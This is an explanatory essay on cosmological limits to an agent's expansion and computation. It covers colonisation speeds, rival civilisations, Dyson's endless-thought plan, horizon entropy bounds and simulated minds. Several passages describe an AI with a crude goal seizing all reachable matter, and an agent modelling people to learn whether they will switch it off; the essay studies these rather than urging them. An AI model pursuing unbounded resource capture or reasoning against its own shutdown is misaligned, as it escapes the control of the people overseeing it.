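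Delay is therefore worthwhile if it brings even small improvements. Raising the top speed from 50 to 51 percent of light speed adds 6 percent to the volume an agent can reach, enough to make up for nearly 300 million years of waiting. An agent that wanted as many galaxies as possible should wait a million years if starting today would make failure even 0.03 percent more likely. The starlight wasted in the meantime matters little if the agent can use more efficient energy sources. Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy.

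An agent that cares less about results the later they come would have practically no reason to go to distant galaxies, because it would use resources on the launch now and get the galaxy much later. If it discounts the future by only a millionth a year, a galaxy a billion light-years away is worth about 10⁻⁴³⁴ of what it would be worth if the agent could have it now. Such an agent might still rush to take the Earth's resources.

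### Losing contact with most of the territory

Sending probes to a galaxy is easier than hearing back from it. The physicist Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light could still cover, 16.6 billion light-years by his figures, as a budget. A probe moving at a fraction v of light speed to a galaxy at distance R uses up R/v of the budget. Every message between that galaxy and home uses another R. The colony can therefore exchange n messages with home only if

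R/v + nR ≤ 16.6 billion light-years.

Probes travelling at a fraction v of light speed can get as far as 16.6v billion light-years. They can send at least one message that reaches home from 1/(1 + v)³ of the volume they eventually reach, which is half of it at 26 percent of light speed.

| Expansion speed | Share of reachable universe settled | Share of territory that can signal home | Share that can also get a reply |
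|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| 26% | 1.8% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 51% | 17% | 6% |
| 99% | 97% | 13% | 4% |

Faster expansion still enlarges the region in contact but adds even more territory outside it. Two-way communication is slow everywhere. Over all future time, we could exchange about 2,770 messages with the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, 6 million light-years away, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light-years.

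How much the limit on contact matters depends on the agent's goal. Olson shows that colonies outside the region of contact are worth nothing to Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet. By the time probes arrive there, neither the results of calculations done there nor any attacker passing through can reach home, so this agent should stop expanding at the edge of the region. Minsky's theorem-proving machine should stop there too, since a proof found farther out would never reach home. It could use the matter in at most an eighth of the reachable universe, or about 2 billion galaxies, and answers from most of those would take billions of years to arrive.

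A goal that depends only on a total count, such as making paperclips anywhere, does not require contact between galaxy clusters. Machines in each cluster can make their own paperclips, and all of these count toward the total even though nobody can ever add them up. Losing contact therefore does not hinder the goal as long as the distant machines continue to pursue it.

It seems misleading to call such a domain one agent, though. Its parts can't pool what they learn or agree on a change of plan, so it is more like many agents that began with the same goal. It is uncertain whether they would keep that goal. Ord warns that values could drift over billions of years until something very different had replaced the original civilization. Armstrong and Sandberg are more optimistic because their plan has so few stages. They contrast it with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which settlers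 make many short hops and evolution favours those that expand fastest and waste the most. But even with few stages, values could still drift after arrival, when each colony has billions of years to itself.

Olson points out that expansion can continue even if the original goal is lost to such drift, since each colony needs only some reason of its own to settle the next galaxy. The territory could then keep growing long after it stopped serving the agent that began the expansion.

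### Expansion into a universe with rivals

All these figures assume that the rest of the reachable universe contains no other civilizations. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models a universe where expanding civilizations start at random places and times. Each one grows as a sphere until it runs into others, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Olson mentions that such an expansion might begin with an AI accident, in which a self-improving system has a crude goal that gives it no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy.

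In his default case, the civilizations expand at half the speed of light, and one appears every billion years in each 100 cubes of unoccupied space, with each cube a billion light-years on a side. They would already occupy about 88 percent of the universe. A civilization that started now would end up with an average of 0.31 cubes, compared with about 2,400 if it expanded at the same speed without rivals. By Ord's estimate of how densely galaxies fill space, the smaller volume contains 280,000 galaxies and the larger about 2 billion.

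A civilization also loses more by delaying if it has rivals. In the same scenario, a very early civilization gets several hundred times as much space as one that starts today. The two start about six billion years apart, so the average loss is only around 0.1 percent per million years. That is several times Ord's figure, but still too small to be a reason to rush within a human lifetime.

Better technology may not help a latecomer, because its rivals can have it too. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers what happens if we see another civilization just beginning to expand and then expand at the same speed. Because the light takes time to reach us, a civilization expanding at 90 percent of light speed has already covered 90 percent of the distance to us by the time we first see it. For a rival 3 billion light-years away, his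 formula gives the following volumes, in the same cubes.

| Speed of both civilizations | Our volume if alone | Our volume with the rival | Share we keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 2,440 | 860 | 35% |
| 75% | 8,200 | 1,350 | 16% |
| 90% | 14,200 | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 18,900 | 120 | 0.6% |

If all civilizations share the same maximum expansion speed, raising it beyond about 75 percent of light speed leaves a latecomer with less matter. At about that speed, two rivals that started before us and lie 90 degrees apart in our sky could eventually block our expansion in every direction.

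*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that rivals like these probably exist. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so it is odd that humanity has appeared when the universe is only 13.8 billion years old. The paper's explanation is that "grabby" aliens spread quickly, change the places they occupy and prevent new civilizations from appearing there, so a civilization can arise only early, before these aliens reach its region. The model has three parameters, each of which the paper estimates to within about a factor of four: how fast the aliens expand, how often they arise, and how steeply their chance of arising increases with time. The paper concludes that grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, that each group will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we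 could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

### Doubts about the rivals

Nobody has seen an expanding civilization, so both models rest on indirect reasoning. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) gives a plausible range of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰ per cube per billion years for the rate at which civilizations at humanity's stage arise. Near the bottom of that range, we would have the reachable universe to ourselves. Olson's default case is one convenient choice from this range, and he says it shouldn't be taken as the most probable.

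Hanson and colleagues narrow the range by using the date when humanity appeared as evidence, which works only if that date is surprisingly early. If complex life can arise only around stars like the Sun, which last about 10 billion years, humanity isn't especially early and no deadline is needed to explain when it appeared. Olson's model makes roughly this assumption, allowing planets only 6 billion years for life to evolve. Hanson's argument therefore depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable, which astronomers haven't settled.

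The conclusions also depend on how we reason from our own existence. Olson and Ord use the self-indication assumption, which favours theories that predict more observers in our situation. Slower expansion leaves more empty space for civilizations like ours, so applying the assumption means dividing the probability of each speed v by v³. Someone who initially thought 10 and 90 percent of light speed equally likely should then favour the slower speed by 729 to 1. The assumption also favours a low chance that civilizations like ours ever expand. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept it. If it is right, an agent from Earth should expect to reach far fewer galaxies than Ord's 20 billion, even without rivals.

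The absence of visible aliens is also weak evidence that we are alone. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, call it a mistake to draw that conclusion, since people have barely begun to look for probes or traces of past visits. Hanson and colleagues estimate the aliens' speed partly from our not seeing them, which assumes that they would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines could spread without any obvious sign. Ord describes how they might do this by delaying all visible activity in each galaxy until its light could no longer warn anyone they hadn't yet reached.

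Both models also leave out trade, alliances and war. Olson assumes that neighbours don't share resources or fight over them, and admits that this is only a starting point. An agent might gain or lose territory by conquest, and it might use much of its resources to defend its border.

If rivals exist, they could limit an agent even without a cosmological horizon. Ord points out that in a large enough universe, other civilizations would still arise somewhere, however unlikely each one was. The agent would eventually meet them on every side, so its share of the matter would again be finite.

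## Waiting for a colder universe: is the total amount of computation finite?

An agent that has taken all the matter it can reach might still increase the total computation it performs over its lifetime by waiting, because the universe is cooling. The least energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the heat sink, so a joule saved for a colder future can power more erasures. If the universe cooled towards absolute zero forever, a finite store of energy might power infinitely many operations.

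### Dyson's plan for endless thought

In 1979 Freeman Dyson, who had earlier proposed surrounding stars with solar collectors, worked out how life might last forever in a universe that never stops expanding. He assumed that thinking depends on how a brain is organized, not on what it is made of, so minds could move into bodies suited to the cold. He also assumed that a mind at half the temperature thinks at half the speed but notices no difference.

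Each thought then produces the same amount of entropy at any temperature, so at half the temperature it releases half the heat. Because the thoughts also come half as often, the mind produces only a quarter of the heat per second. But Dyson showed that the power a fixed amount of matter can radiate falls at least as fast as the cube of its temperature. At half the temperature, the mind can radiate at most an eighth as much heat per second, so it has to sleep at least half the time to radiate the excess.

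Suppose a civilization halves its temperature in every cycle of waking and sleeping. In each cycle it does as much thinking as it could in a billion years at 300 kelvin, and it uses one unit of energy in the first cycle.

| Cycle | Temperature | Energy used | Time awake (billion years) | Length of cycle (billion years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 150 K | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 75 K | 1/4 | 4 | 16 |
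| 4 | 37.5 K | 1/8 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.6 K | 1/512 | 512 | 262,144 |

The energy used is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2, while the amount of thinking grows by the same step in every cycle, without limit. More generally, if the temperature falls as t⁻ᵖ, the total thinking is proportional to ∫t⁻²ᵖ dt and the total energy to ∫t⁻³ᵖ dt. The thinking is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and the energy is finite if p is more than 1/3, so any p that meets both conditions allows unlimited thinking on finite energy. The table uses 1/2. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as the human species could live forever on about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in a few hours.

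He also wanted this society to have a memory that keeps growing, because a mind that lives forever with a fixed memory must eventually forget where it came from. A fixed number of atoms can store only a limited number of digital bits, so he suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, the angle can be measured to more decimal places, and the amount of information it can hold grows with the logarithm of time.

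### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Dyson's plan needs a sky that keeps getting colder. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and Krauss and Starkman worked out the consequences for the plan. If a cosmological constant causes the acceleration, the cosmological horizon gives off extremely faint heat radiation, much as a black hole does, at a temperature that never falls. A radiator can get colder than that only with a refrigerator, which uses up whatever energy the lower temperature saves.

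The horizon's final temperature is about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, so the halving in the table would have to stop after about 107 cycles. The civilization would then have enough energy for fewer than two more cycles. Accelerating expansion would also make Dyson's proposed memory unworkable, because distant stars disappear beyond the horizon.

Krauss and Starkman have further objections that apply even without a cosmological constant. A sleeping civilization needs an alarm clock, which uses some energy and will eventually break when nobody is awake to repair it, and a civilization with finite matter can build only finitely many spares. The sleepers may also lose thermal contact with the sky, because in an expanding universe each particle meets only a finite number of background photons over all future time. And a very cold radiator emits almost no heat once the typical heat energy falls below the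 gaps between its energy levels.

Krauss and Starkman's most general objection is that no finite object has an infinite series of ever lower energy states. A computer that gives off heat during a step loses energy unless something replaces it. With a finite store of energy, it would need such a series to perform infinitely many of these steps.

Gathering energy forever wouldn't yield an unlimited supply either. If the universe's expansion were slowing down, an unlimited amount of matter could eventually become observable. But matter thins out as space expands, and Krauss and Starkman calculate that any machine collecting it would still gather only a finite amount of energy.

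### The temperature of the horizon

The horizon's temperature depends only on how fast space is expanding:

T = ħH/(2πk)

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and H is the expansion rate, the fraction by which distances grow per second. Nobody has detected this radiation. Physicists predict it by combining quantum theory with general relativity, as they do for the radiation from black holes.

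*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives the temperature as 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, while Gurses gives 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰. The larger figure matches today's expansion rate. But matter still makes up about 31 percent of the universe's energy, and as it thins out, the rate will fall to √0.69, or 83 percent, of its present value. The temperature will fall in proportion, to 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, so Gurses's figure is better for the far future.

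The radiation that fills space is now at 2.725 kelvin, and its temperature halves each time the universe's expansion doubles distances, which will eventually happen every 12 billion years. After 100 halvings, or about 1.2 trillion years, the radiation will be as cold as the cosmological horizon, and waiting longer will bring no further cooling.

### The most energy anyone could bring home

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman use the horizon's temperature to calculate a limit on all future computing by a single observer. They imagine a shell of self-copying machines that spreads at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam the radiation back to the observer.

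A machine that must send energy back to the observer can travel only half the distance to the horizon, so it can reach only an eighth of the volume inside it. The expansion of space stretches the returning light, which loses seven eighths of its energy on average. The observer therefore receives 1/64 of the energy of the matter now inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Dividing this by the energy needed to erase one bit at the horizon's temperature gives a maximum of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

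The machines could instead compute where they are and send home only the results. That would avoid the loss in transit, but each machine would have to finish before it lost contact with home. Krauss and Starkman find that the total is several times smaller this way. Both versions assume that the machines can use dark matter, which makes up about five sixths of all matter.

Their 600-year limit on Moore's law is based on this total. It corresponds to 400 doublings from a single bit, one every 18 months, because 2⁴⁰⁰ is about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. If we start instead from the 2.7 × 10³³ operations that today's logic gates could perform in a year with the power of all data centres, doubling every 18 months would use up the total in about 430 years.

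Neither date is a useful forecast, because the calculation uses matter from billions of light-years away. In 600 years, an agent can send machines out and get energy back from at most 300 light-years away.

### Sleeping until the sky is cold

Sandberg and colleagues ask how an agent can get the most computing from a finite store of energy. They propose aestivation, named after the way some snails and lungfish lie dormant through a hot season. The agent would spread quickly, secure its matter, and then do almost nothing until the universe is much colder. Even with reversible computers, it would have to erase some bits. The table shows what it would gain by waiting.

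| Heat sink | Temperature | Least energy per erasure | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air at room temperature | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Sky today | 2.725 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Sky in about 340 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | 10³¹ |
| Horizon, from about 1.2 trillion years on | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 4.7 × 10⁵² |

One joule is enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits at the temperature of the cosmological horizon as at the temperature of today's sky. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the Earth's mass, converted to energy and used once the universe has cooled that far, would power more computing than the mass of the whole observable universe would if used today.

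An agent that uses its energy quickly can't get the full benefit of a colder universe, because using energy heats it up. If it spreads its heat over a sphere 160 million light-years in radius, about the size of a supercluster of galaxies, even one watt keeps the sphere at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, about ten billion billion times as hot as the horizon. The temperature rises with the fourth root of the power, so using energy 10,000 times more slowly allows ten times as many erasures in total. The next table applies this to an agent with the ordinary matter of one supercluster.

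| Working temperature | Power | Running time | Total erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 2 × 10⁹³ |
| Close to the horizon's | almost zero | more than 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ |

Sandberg and colleagues print 10⁸⁰ for the first total, but their formula gives about 10⁹⁰. Some theories predict that protons decay, but the first agent would finish before losing its matter that way. The last agent waits about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape. Sandberg and colleagues consider the middle case more realistic. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, most memory errors come from quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through barriers they lack the energy to cross. Further cooling doesn't prevent these errors, so the gain over computing at today's sky temperature is a factor of 270 million instead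 of 10³⁰.

Sandberg and colleagues propose aestivation as a solution to the Fermi paradox. Perhaps we see no aliens because they are asleep. But a sleeping civilization would still lose matter, since gas escapes from galaxies, large stars collapse into black holes, and the expansion of the universe carries other galaxies out of reach. They calculate that an agent able to use dark matter and thin gas as fuel could increase the mass of its supercluster about 2,700 times by bringing in matter from outside, and that the effort would be very visible. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post by one of them announcing the hypothesis, raises the same problem: even if the aliens were asleep, automatic machines should be collecting gas between the galaxies and stopping stars from drifting away.

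### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett and colleagues think the thermodynamic argument for sleeping is wrong. Sandberg and colleagues treat all of an agent's fuel as ready to do work, and the sky as the only place to put entropy. Under these assumptions, every erased bit sends kT ln 2 of heat into the sky, so it makes sense to wait until the sky's temperature, T, is low. But the universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and these can absorb entropy too. The agent uses up negentropy, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit whatever the temperature of the sky.

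The two aluminium blocks from the first section show why. After powering 1.2 × 10²⁵ erasures, both are at 300 kelvin. The entropy of the erased bits stays in the blocks, so the agent still has all their energy and can use it later, when the sky is far colder than the blocks.

If we assume, unrealistically, that the blocks' heat capacity stays constant down to absolute zero, the blocks can then power about 2.9 × 10⁵⁸ more erasures. If the agent had also saved the first temperature difference, it could have made exactly 1.2 × 10²⁵ more erasures at the end. Each erasure made today therefore prevents one future erasure, not 10³⁰.

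An agent loses the benefit of a colder future only if it lets heat escape into the open sky, where it can't get it back. According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting becomes useful only once the agent controls all the matter it can reach well enough to prevent any wasteful flow of heat, and has used up every difference within that matter, so that it is all at one temperature. Today's universe, with its hot stars and cold gas, is nowhere near that state.

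### The greedy agent and the patient one

Suppose an agent has reached that state. All its matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and the only remaining source of negentropy is the difference between this matter and a sky at temperature T. An ideal engine between them can erase at most

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)) bits.

Bennett and colleagues compare two strategies. A greedy agent runs the engine now and keeps running it as the sky cools, while a patient agent waits until the sky reaches its final temperature and then runs the engine once. If the two blocks start at 300 kelvin, the greedy agent immediately gets 2.2 × 10²⁸ erasures from today's sky, leaving its blocks at 2.725 kelvin.

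It gains almost nothing afterwards, because the blocks never get much warmer than the sky. If it waited for the sky's temperature to halve, it could make another 6.4 × 10²⁵ erasures, but running the engine ten times during that halving would give only 5.1 × 10²⁴, and a hundred times only 5 × 10²³. Running the engine continuously gives nothing. The patient agent gets 2.9 × 10⁵⁸ erasures in total, so at this stage Sandberg and colleagues are right about the factor of 10³⁰.

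Bennett and colleagues then describe a way to avoid waiting even here. The agent builds an insulated, empty box and traps some of the sky's radiation in it. The box is as cold as the sky, so the agent can run its engine between its warmer matter and the box. The entropy goes into the trapped radiation, which the agent still controls, so it loses nothing it could have used later. When the box has warmed up, the agent builds another.

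Each new box needs more matter, but that matter only has to hold heat in. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the sky is another reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including matter that is already at one temperature and good for nothing else. The agent that Sandberg and colleagues describe also seizes its matter early, but the two groups disagree about whether it should then lie dormant until the universe is colder.

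Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarized his argument fairly, but that doesn't mean he accepted their objection. Their central point follows from the second law and seems right. Their results about the very distant future are less certain because they ignore the limits of insulation, the finite size of atoms and the increasing time a thinning sky takes to absorb heat. At the horizon's temperature, a typical photon would have a wavelength about eight times the distance to the horizon, and formulas for ordinary engines and radiators may not work there for either the patient agent or the boxes.

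### Black holes as cold sinks

Some black holes are already colder than the sky, so an agent that wants a colder heat sink doesn't have to wait for the universe to cool. A black hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its mass, and any hole heavier than about 4.5 × 10²² kilograms, a little over half the mass of the Moon, is colder than today's sky. A hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin. The one at the centre of the Milky Way is about 4 million times as heavy and has a temperature of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ kelvin. With that hole as the heat sink, the minimum energy for erasing a bit would be about 190 trillion times lower than with today's sky.

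Gurses explains that heat dropped into a black hole raises the hole's entropy by the heat divided by the hole's temperature, so a little heat carries away a lot of entropy when the hole is very cold. Pointing a warm radiator at the hole isn't enough, because the heat still leaves at the radiator's temperature. The agent would need either an ideal engine between its computers and the hole or radiators almost as cold as the hole, and nobody has designed either one. Radiators that cold would also shed heat extremely slowly.

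Sandberg and colleagues mention this alternative in a footnote. A black hole of a billion solar masses will stay colder than the sky for more than 500 billion years. This weakens their case for sleeping, since an agent living near such a black hole already has a heat sink far colder than the 10⁻⁸ kelvin they consider realistic for the distant future.

Black holes can't get around the horizon's limit. An uncharged, non-rotating black hole is never colder than the horizon of the same universe. The largest possible one has a mass of 4.3 × 10⁵² kilograms and a temperature √3 times that of the horizon in empty space. Gurses calculates that in growing to this size, it can absorb only about a third as much entropy as the horizon can hold. Black holes with a lot of charge or spin can be colder, but the total entropy the region can hold still limits the agent.

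### The lifetime total for one region

That total comes from the area of the horizon. Like a black hole, the horizon has an entropy proportional to its area:

S = kA/(4ℓ²)

where ℓ is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. At the final expansion rate the horizon is 17.3 billion light-years away, or 1.64 × 10²⁶ metres, which gives an area of 3.4 × 10⁵³ square metres. The entropy is then about 3.2 × 10¹²² k. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 4.7 × 10¹²² bits, which Gurses rounds to 5 × 10¹²².

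Erasing a random bit moves at least one bit of entropy somewhere else. If a region and its horizon can never hold more than 5 × 10¹²² bits of entropy, an agent confined to the region can never erase more than that many random bits. This limit holds regardless of when the agent erases them, how cold its radiators are, or whether the entropy goes into space, a black hole or a box.

An agent would run out of energy well before it reached this limit. The table compares the limit with some finite stores of energy. All but the first are used at the horizon's temperature.

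| Store | Total erasures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matter of one supercluster, used at 10⁻⁸ K | 2 × 10⁹³ |
| The same, used at the horizon's temperature | 10¹¹⁵ |
| All the energy that Krauss and Starkman's machines could bring home | 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ |
| The 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg of usable matter in the reachable universe | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |
| Limit for one region, whatever its contents | 5 × 10¹²² |

The fourth row is the total for an agent that spreads through the whole reachable universe, even if its parts lose contact with each other. Each cluster of galaxies would eventually have its own horizon, and so its own limit of 5 × 10¹²². But spreading out does not create more matter, so the total for all the clusters is still finite.

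The limit is well supported but not certain. It assumes that the second law holds for horizons as well as for ordinary matter, which physicists have proved only for simplified models. It also relies on Bousso's argument about how much information a region with a positive cosmological constant can contain. Above all, it assumes that the cosmological constant does not change over time.

### Whether reversible steps escape the total

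The limit applies to erasures, so it does not cover reversible steps, which erase nothing. For reversible steps, Gurses gives only a rate limit of 2.3 × 10¹⁰³ per second for the whole region, which follows from the Margolus-Levitin bound. If a machine ran forever, the total number of reversible steps it could perform would have no limit.

Errors prevent this. Suppose one operation in 10¹⁵ goes wrong at random. Recording which one takes about 50 bits, which the machine eventually has to erase, so 5 × 10¹²² erasures allow about 10¹³⁶ operations. Better engineering can raise this number, but it could be infinite only if errors became rarer fast enough for their total to stay finite. The horizon's radiation never gets weaker, which makes that practically impossible.

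The hardware wears out too. Sandberg and colleagues cite Dyson's estimate that over about 10⁶⁵ years atoms tunnel past one another, so even rock flows like a liquid. A machine that lasted longer would have to keep rebuilding itself and erasing information about the damage.

If dark energy is constant, even a perfect machine could perform only a finite number of distinct computations, with or without reversible computing. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the matter in a supercluster could store about 10⁶⁹ bits. Without new input, a machine with that much memory would start to repeat itself after at most 2 to the power of 10⁶⁹ steps.

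### What happens if dark energy changes

Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, show how much of this depends on dark energy being a cosmological constant. If w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, has any fixed value above the cosmological constant's −1 and below −1/3, the expansion still accelerates, but the expansion rate gradually falls and the horizon cools. In the long run, the horizon's temperature falls as 1/t. Dyson's civilization needs to cool only as fast as t⁻ᵖ, with p between 1/3 and 1/2, so the sky stays colder than the civilization and his plan works again.

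Even a very small difference from −1 is enough to keep the horizon cooling. If w stayed at −0.95, the horizon's temperature would halve in about 200 billion years, halve again over the next 400 billion, and so on without end. Each halving would quadruple the horizon's area, so the limit on erasures would keep rising too.

Freese and Kinney also consider models in which w changes over time because a field spread through space slowly loses energy. If the field's energy is proportional to φⁿ, where φ is the field's strength, Dyson's plan works when n is less than −2. The horizon cools as t⁻¹ᐟ² when n = −4, which is just fast enough, but only as t⁻¹ᐟ⁵ when n = −1, which is too slow for the plan to work.

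They answer Krauss and Starkman's objection about the ladder of energy states by arguing that the size of the horizon sets the lowest energy a quantum state can have, so new, lower states become available as the horizon grows. They call this argument speculative and aren't sure that such a system still counts as finite. It also doesn't solve the problem of the broken alarm clock. They agree that memory stays finite, because the accelerating expansion keeps new matter out of reach. They conclude that life could go on forever, but that any individual would eventually die.

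If w is below −1, waiting is the wrong strategy. The expansion rate rises and the horizon gets hotter, so erasing bits takes more energy later. Krauss and Starkman find much lower limits on computation in this case. Computing on the spot as soon as possible is better than bringing energy home, by a factor of up to 10¹⁰ if w is about −1.2.

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed that life in a collapsing universe could perform infinitely many computations in the last moments, as the available energy grew without limit. Dyson had calculated that life in such a universe would need infinite energy for even a finite amount of thought. Tipler's idea has had little support since 1998, when astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, though the universe could still collapse if dark energy eventually becomes negative.

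The best current evidence on whether dark energy is changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. In March 2025 the DESI team published results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with observations of exploding stars and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, these results fit a weakening dark energy better than a constant one. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars the team used. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 2.8 result about once in 200 tries and a 4.2 result about once in 37,000. Later in 2025, a recalibration of the set that gave 4.2 lowered its figure to 3.2, below the 5 that physicists usually want before they call something a discovery.

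In the combined fit that first gave 4.2, w is now about −0.75, which is in the range where Dyson's plan could work. But the same fit has w below −1 in the past, which the simple fields that Freese and Kinney studied can't produce. The fit is also only a formula chosen to describe the last several billion years. Dark energy could weaken for a while and then settle at a new constant value, which would give the universe a larger, colder horizon and a higher but still finite total amount of computation. No measurement could show that w is exactly −1, and any lasting difference matters over an infinite time.

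## Simulated minds and worlds: how much content the limits allow

An agent able to erase 10¹²⁰ bits over its lifetime could use all of that capacity on simulations, because it can always add another person, another planet or finer detail. Many other tasks, such as proving a theorem or making a sufficiently accurate forecast, eventually end.

### Three reasons to run simulations

An agent's goal may be to maximize the number of simulated things, just as a paperclip maker's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. For example, an agent that values happy lives and treats simulated lives as equal to biological ones has a use for every computing operation it can get.

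An agent with a different goal might simulate people to predict them. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that even reading the instructions on a toaster oven involves working out what the writer meant. An agent that bargains with people, or wants to know whether they will switch it off, has much stronger reasons to model them. It may also try many versions of each person, because it doesn't know exactly what they believe or want, so it could build more models than the 8 billion people alive. It might also model alien rivals and future versions of itself that it is considering building.

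Agents might also simulate whole worlds to plan and learn. *Dreams of AIXI*, an online essay, argues this from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that reproduces all its observations and uses these programs to predict the results of its actions. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold. If a fairly short program can describe our universe, AIXI runs that program and recreates the universe, including the people in it. The essay concludes that any sufficiently powerful intelligence will create simulated universes, whatever its goals.

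The last step is weak because AIXI can run every program, while an agent with limited computing resources has reason to use the least demanding prediction that is good enough. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without simulating the Moon's rocks. Arbital similarly notes that an advanced agent might use probabilities to reason about a whole range of possible people at once, without working through any one of them in detail. Prediction and planning therefore give an agent reasons to do a lot of modelling, but only a goal measured by the number of simulations guarantees that it will always want more.

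### Why the number of simulated people matters

Bostrom suggested the word "mindcrime" for harm that an AI does inside its own computations, for example if they contain trillions of suffering conscious beings. An agent that simulates people to find out how they respond to threats may be threatening real people. If it then deletes the simulations, it may be killing them. According to Arbital, mindcrime could be orders of magnitude worse than all human tragedies so far.

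Philosophers disagree about whether simulated people could feel anything. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001) assumes that they could if the computer reproduced the processes of a brain in fine enough detail, perhaps neuron by neuron. One objection is that simulated pain should hurt nobody, just as simulated rain makes nothing wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies by separating what a computer itself does from how an outsider might describe it. On this view, some simulations could be conscious, but not all.

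Even a small chance that simulated people can suffer matters if there are enough of them. If we put that chance at one in a million, an agent that mistreats 10³⁰ of them still risks harming far more people than have ever lived.

One possible safeguard is a test that identifies programs that are definitely not people, so that the agent runs only those. The test may return "don't know" as often as necessary, but it must never approve a program that is a person. Such a test is hard to design because it also has to approve programs complex enough to make useful predictions about people. The agent might even have to model people in detail to learn what they mean by "a person", and so cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

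A commenter on Arbital doubts that this problem is so serious. The commenter argues that even an AI with a rough understanding of people's wishes would know which calculations might upset them, and could ask first or avoid the doubtful ones. This seems reasonable if doubtful cases are rare, but if the best ways of predicting people are all doubtful, avoiding them would make the agent much worse at its task.

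### The computing needed for a mind

Bostrom's figures come from his simulation argument, which concludes that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilizations like ours die out before they can simulate their ancestors, nearly all that could do so choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If an average civilization like ours leads to N simulated histories, each with as many people as the original, then a fraction N/(N + 1) of these people live in simulations. The argument therefore requires computers powerful enough to make N large.

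Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. The first scales up from the processing in the retina, which scientists understand fairly well, and comes to 10¹⁴ operations per second. The second is based on the number of synapses (connections between neurons) and how often neurons fire, and comes to 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Simulating the inner workings of each synapse could take more, while leaving out the brain's redundancy could reduce the total.

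He estimates the operations in all of human mental history by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each and by the operations per second, and gets 10³² to 10³⁵. But the calculation uses 3 million seconds in a year instead of 31.5 million. Correcting that and a rounding error gives 1.6 × 10³⁴ to 1.6 × 10³⁷.

Bostrom compares his total with the capacity of a computer the mass of a large planet, which by Bradbury's estimate could perform 10⁴² operations per second using about a quarter of the Sun's output. It could simulate humanity's whole mental history in less than a ten-millionth of a second by Bostrom's figures, or in at most 16 millionths of a second by the corrected ones. With only the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, the same computer would take between 13 seconds and about four hours. Even then, it could run thousands of human histories a year, so the energy supply gives little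 reason to reject the argument.

### How many brains one star could run

At 300 kelvin, the Sun's output allows 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures per second. The number of brains this could simulate depends on how many bits the computer erases for each operation of the simulated brain. The table covers several assumptions. Its last row assumes the logic gates of 2023, with 300 gates switching for each operation, as in a simple circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers.

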